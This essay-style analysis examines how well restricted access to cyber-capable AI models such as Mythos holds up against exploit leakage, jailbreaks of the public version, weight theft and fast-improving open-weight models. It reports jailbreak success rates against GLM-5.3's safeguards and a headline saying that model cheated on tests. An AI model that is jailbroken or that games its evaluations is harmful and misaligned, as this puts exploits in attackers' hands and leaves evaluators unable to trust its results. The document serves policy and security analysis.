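Google DeepMind scored 50% on measurable containment targets, largely because it tied dangerous capabilities to security levels from the research institute RAND, which describe how strong an attacker a developer should be able to keep out. The other ten companies scored zero.

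The last row is the most relevant to customer access, because Stelling and colleagues count restricting a model to vetted users among the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI scored 75% for describing in words what these safeguards should achieve. But none of the 12 companies set a measurable threshold, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard has met its target.

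These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with good security and a vague policy would score badly. The study used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The study came from SaferAI, which had helped to write G42's framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a broader assessment from July 2026, gave nine companies grades from B- to F for their safety frameworks. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found four leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the index combines 37 indicators and does not certify how safely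 any model performs in use.

Neither assessment tested a restricted-access program. A study by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) came closer, matching kinds of outside access to frontier models with their risks. The study is an admittedly incomplete guide to possible risks and did not audit anyone's controls. No independent audit of the Cyber Verification Program or Daybreak appears to have been published by early December 2026.

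An auditor could test a developer's vetting much as the company tests its own controls. With the developer's consent, the auditor could submit 59 applications from invented testing firms. If the developer rejected them all, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it admits fewer than about 5% of impostors of that quality. Real criminals may prepare better documents than the auditor, so passing would be a minimum standard. But the test would give customers and governments a number that neither developer has published.

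## Harm that correct access control does not prevent

Suppose Anthropic and the electricity company pass every test, so that each request can be traced to a named person, vetting stops every impostor, and access ends within minutes of a decision to revoke it. An approved user could still do harm with output she already has from the model. Outsiders could get past the public version's safeguards, steal the model, or use a similar model from another developer.

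### An exploit outlives the session

At 14:00 the analyst has the model write an exploit for the company's remote-access gateway, and she saves it for her report. At 15:00 the company revokes her access. The exploit and any copies she has emailed still work, because the exploit is an ordinary program that runs without the model. It will work on every gateway of that type until its owner installs a fix.

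An exploit can spread even if the tester is honest. Someone could break into the inbox of a manager who received the report on it. The company can make testers work on a virtual desktop that blocks downloads, but a tester can describe a flaw in a sentence or two, and a skilled listener could rebuild the exploit from that.

A list of unfixed flaws is just as easy to copy. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings from Project Glasswing by early September but had passed fewer than one in ten to the software's maintainers. That left more than 23,000 findings unreported, some of them surely false alarms. A thief with that list could skip the search for flaws. Even if the list stays secret, others may find the same flaws. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger before Anthropic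 reported them.

A customer that has lost access could still use its saved answers to help train another model, a practice called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Anthropic had seen no such attempts on its restricted models.

Revoking a dishonest tester's access still stops her from getting new exploits from the model, though she keeps the ones she has copied. If the developer has kept her conversations, it can also work out which flaws she learned about and ask the maintainers to fix those first. Her copies stop working against a system once its owner installs the fixes.

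### A bypass of the public version

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so anyone who could remove all of Fable's cyber safeguards would have Mythos without applying for it. Attackers also have reason to target other public models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which is generally available, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off on CyScenarioBench, a test of multistage attacks. That is higher than the 61.7% scored by Mythos 5.1, an earlier model restricted to vetted users.

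In June 2026 the US government issued the order that took Fable and Mythos offline because it was worried about one jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it drew out some cyber information in specific circumstances. A universal jailbreak would unblock a wide range of cyber tasks, and nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic also said that the software flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

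Comparing Fable with other models is the right way to judge a single jailbreak, because an attacker gains nothing by tricking Fable into an answer that another product gives freely. But the comparison doesn't show how long the safeguards will hold, and Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The government's case was harder to assess, because Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it published its reply.

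Anthropic's stronger argument is that it can respond to a jailbreak. It tries to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, watches for successful ones and shuts them down. It keeps 30 days of Fable traffic for the same reason. A jailbreak of a hosted model may therefore stop working soon after the developer notices it, but any exploit the attacker has already saved will keep working.

### Stolen weights

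A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer cannot suspend accounts or read logs. Fable's classifiers are separate systems, so copying the weights would not copy them. The stolen model would still have its trained refusals, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

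Limiting Mythos to vetted customers does not reduce the number of copies a thief could target. Mythos and Fable share weights, so every data centre that serves Fable to the public also holds the weights needed to run Mythos.

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
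|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each.

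Developers don't publish their levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay online by June 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts most of them between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If these estimates are right, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal Mythos, but a well-funded intelligence service might succeed. The estimates are not evidence that anyone has stolen it.

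SL5 is far above that. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from May 2026 to write requirements for SL5, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Vetting customers and issuing short-lived tokens would do little against these attackers, because they would target the data centre or its staff instead of a customer's account.

A rival could also steal the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to do so and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some methods. The rival would still have to train its own model, which takes time and a great deal of computing power.

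Stolen weights lose value as other models improve. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had an exceptional tool, but by September anyone could download a model that did almost as well on one test of writing exploits.

### How far behind the open models are

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Releasing one has much the same effect as a theft, since the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The time open-weight models take to match a restricted model is therefore a rough upper limit on how long the restriction can keep that level of skill from attackers.

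AISI published its estimate of that gap in July 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives another estimate, from the research group Epoch AI. At the end of September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of an open-weight model from Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar strength | Gap |
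|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Anthropic, exploit writing | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 5 months |

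In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months, so the lead has probably shrunk. AISI trusts its short tasks more than its network test, which uses few scenarios and has no active defenders.

The last two rows differ on how close GLM-5.3 was to Mythos Preview when GLM-5.3 appeared. On Epoch AI's index it had not caught up, because a lag of six or seven months from August goes back to January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's exploit test, the two models were nearly level. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits and weaker at other parts of an attack.

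Results from the testing firm Irregular fit that explanation. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws planted in open-source code. Code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, so such tests may overstate the model's skill at finding flaws in unfamiliar software.

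The catch-up in exploit writing was abrupt. In July, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. That month, in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said of Mythos's exploit writing that "nothing open-weight is close to that". Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. A developer that plans its restrictions around a steady six-month gap could therefore have less time than it expects.

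Zhipu added safeguards and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison, but Irregular's tests also suggest that the safeguards are weak, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios.

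Some of the skill was available even earlier. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an April experiment by the security company AISLE, in which all eight models tested, some of them small and open, recognised a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, AISLE gave them the code containing the flaw, while Mythos had to find it in a whole operating system, which is much harder.

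### What a delay is worth

The usual objection to restricting a model is that it only delays harm. The evidence on open-weight models largely supports this. AISI itself describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, and its benefit depends on whether they do.

Suppose defenders need 12 months to fix the worst flaws that a new model can find, and a restriction keeps the model's capabilities from attackers for the first five months. If defenders start work at once, the restriction prevents harm, because attackers have seven months to exploit the remaining flaws instead of 12. If defenders wait until the attacks begin, attackers still have 12 months, and the restriction mostly postpones the harm.

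Glasswing was an attempt to make defenders start early. By early September, after five months, Garrity found the following:

| Glasswing findings | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Counted by Anthropic | 26,153 | 100% |
| Reported to maintainers, with no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8% |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 0.9% |
| Fixed, according to Anthropic's ledger | 202 | 0.8% |
| Fixed, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 1.6% |

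Even at the dashboard's higher figure of about 84 fixes a month, fixing the whole list would take 26 years. That is an overestimate, because many findings are minor or wrong. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers scored, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says the slowest step is having people check each finding, so the speed of those people would limit how much a longer delay could help.

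The count of open-source fixes probably leaves out much of the benefit of the first months of restriction, because companies in Glasswing also fixed their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Fixes from large suppliers like these protect the most people.

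A fix protects only those who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then exploit it against users who haven't installed the fix. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 Windows kernel patches, without source code for the kernel.

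An open-weight model can now do similar work. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes an Epoch AI study in which GLM-5.3 received fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet delivered to users. The model built a working attack on each of the six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000. The attacks also needed an unpublished flaw, which the model found itself each time. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts.

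Suppose the maker of the electricity company's gateway publishes a fix on the first of the month, and the company can't restart the gateway until planned maintenance on the 20th. If an attacker needs two days to turn the fix into an exploit, the gateway is exposed for 17 days. Epoch AI advises software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. The electricity company also needs a way to install urgent fixes before the planned date.

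Partial repair protects fewer networks than one might expect, because an attacker may need only one opening. If a network has *n* flaws that would each let an attacker in, and the chance that the company has closed any one of them is *c*, the chance that it has closed them all is

cⁿ,

assuming that the flaws are independent. With five flaws and *c* at 50%, only about 3% of such networks are fully closed. At 90% the figure is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%. Much of a delay's value therefore comes late, when defenders deal with the last few flaws, and a restriction that ends halfway through the work may leave most networks open.

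The value also depends on how many attackers the restriction holds back. It hardly affects a state agency with its own experts, and it doesn't affect a group that can already get similar help from another model. It matters most for criminals who lack the skill to write exploits themselves. If it holds back 30 such groups, each of which would have broken into two organisations a month, there are 300 fewer break-ins over five months, even if nobody fixes any flaws in that time. With three groups, there are 30 fewer. These figures are invented, and a real count would be very hard to make because it would have to include attacks that never took place.

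Sceptics think the true number is low. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) gives their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards, so its launch is weak evidence of what would have happened without them.

GLM-5.3 is a better test because its developer, Zhipu, released the weights. In early October, more than a month after that release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of serious harm. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. After a wave of critical flaws later that month in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, he largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). But he admitted to being nervous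 about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. The wave doesn't settle the question, because disclosed flaws are often ones that defenders found first. So far the evidence favours Lambert's view that open release speeds up existing trouble over predictions of sudden disaster. A few months is a short time to judge by, though, and successful attackers may stay hidden for longer.

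The end of a delay also brings some benefits. Baptista and Chen report Zhipu's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have these tools, not only the customers of a few closed developers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also quotes the objection that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The objection seems right for organisations like the electricity company, which may have the model on release day but still wait weeks to restart a gateway.

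A developer that is unsure how much a delay would help has a good reason to restrict its model first, because it can widen access later but can never recall weights that people have downloaded. Restricting its own model does not stop other developers from releasing theirs, however. Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview restricted for another year, and GLM-5.3 would still have been available from the end of August.
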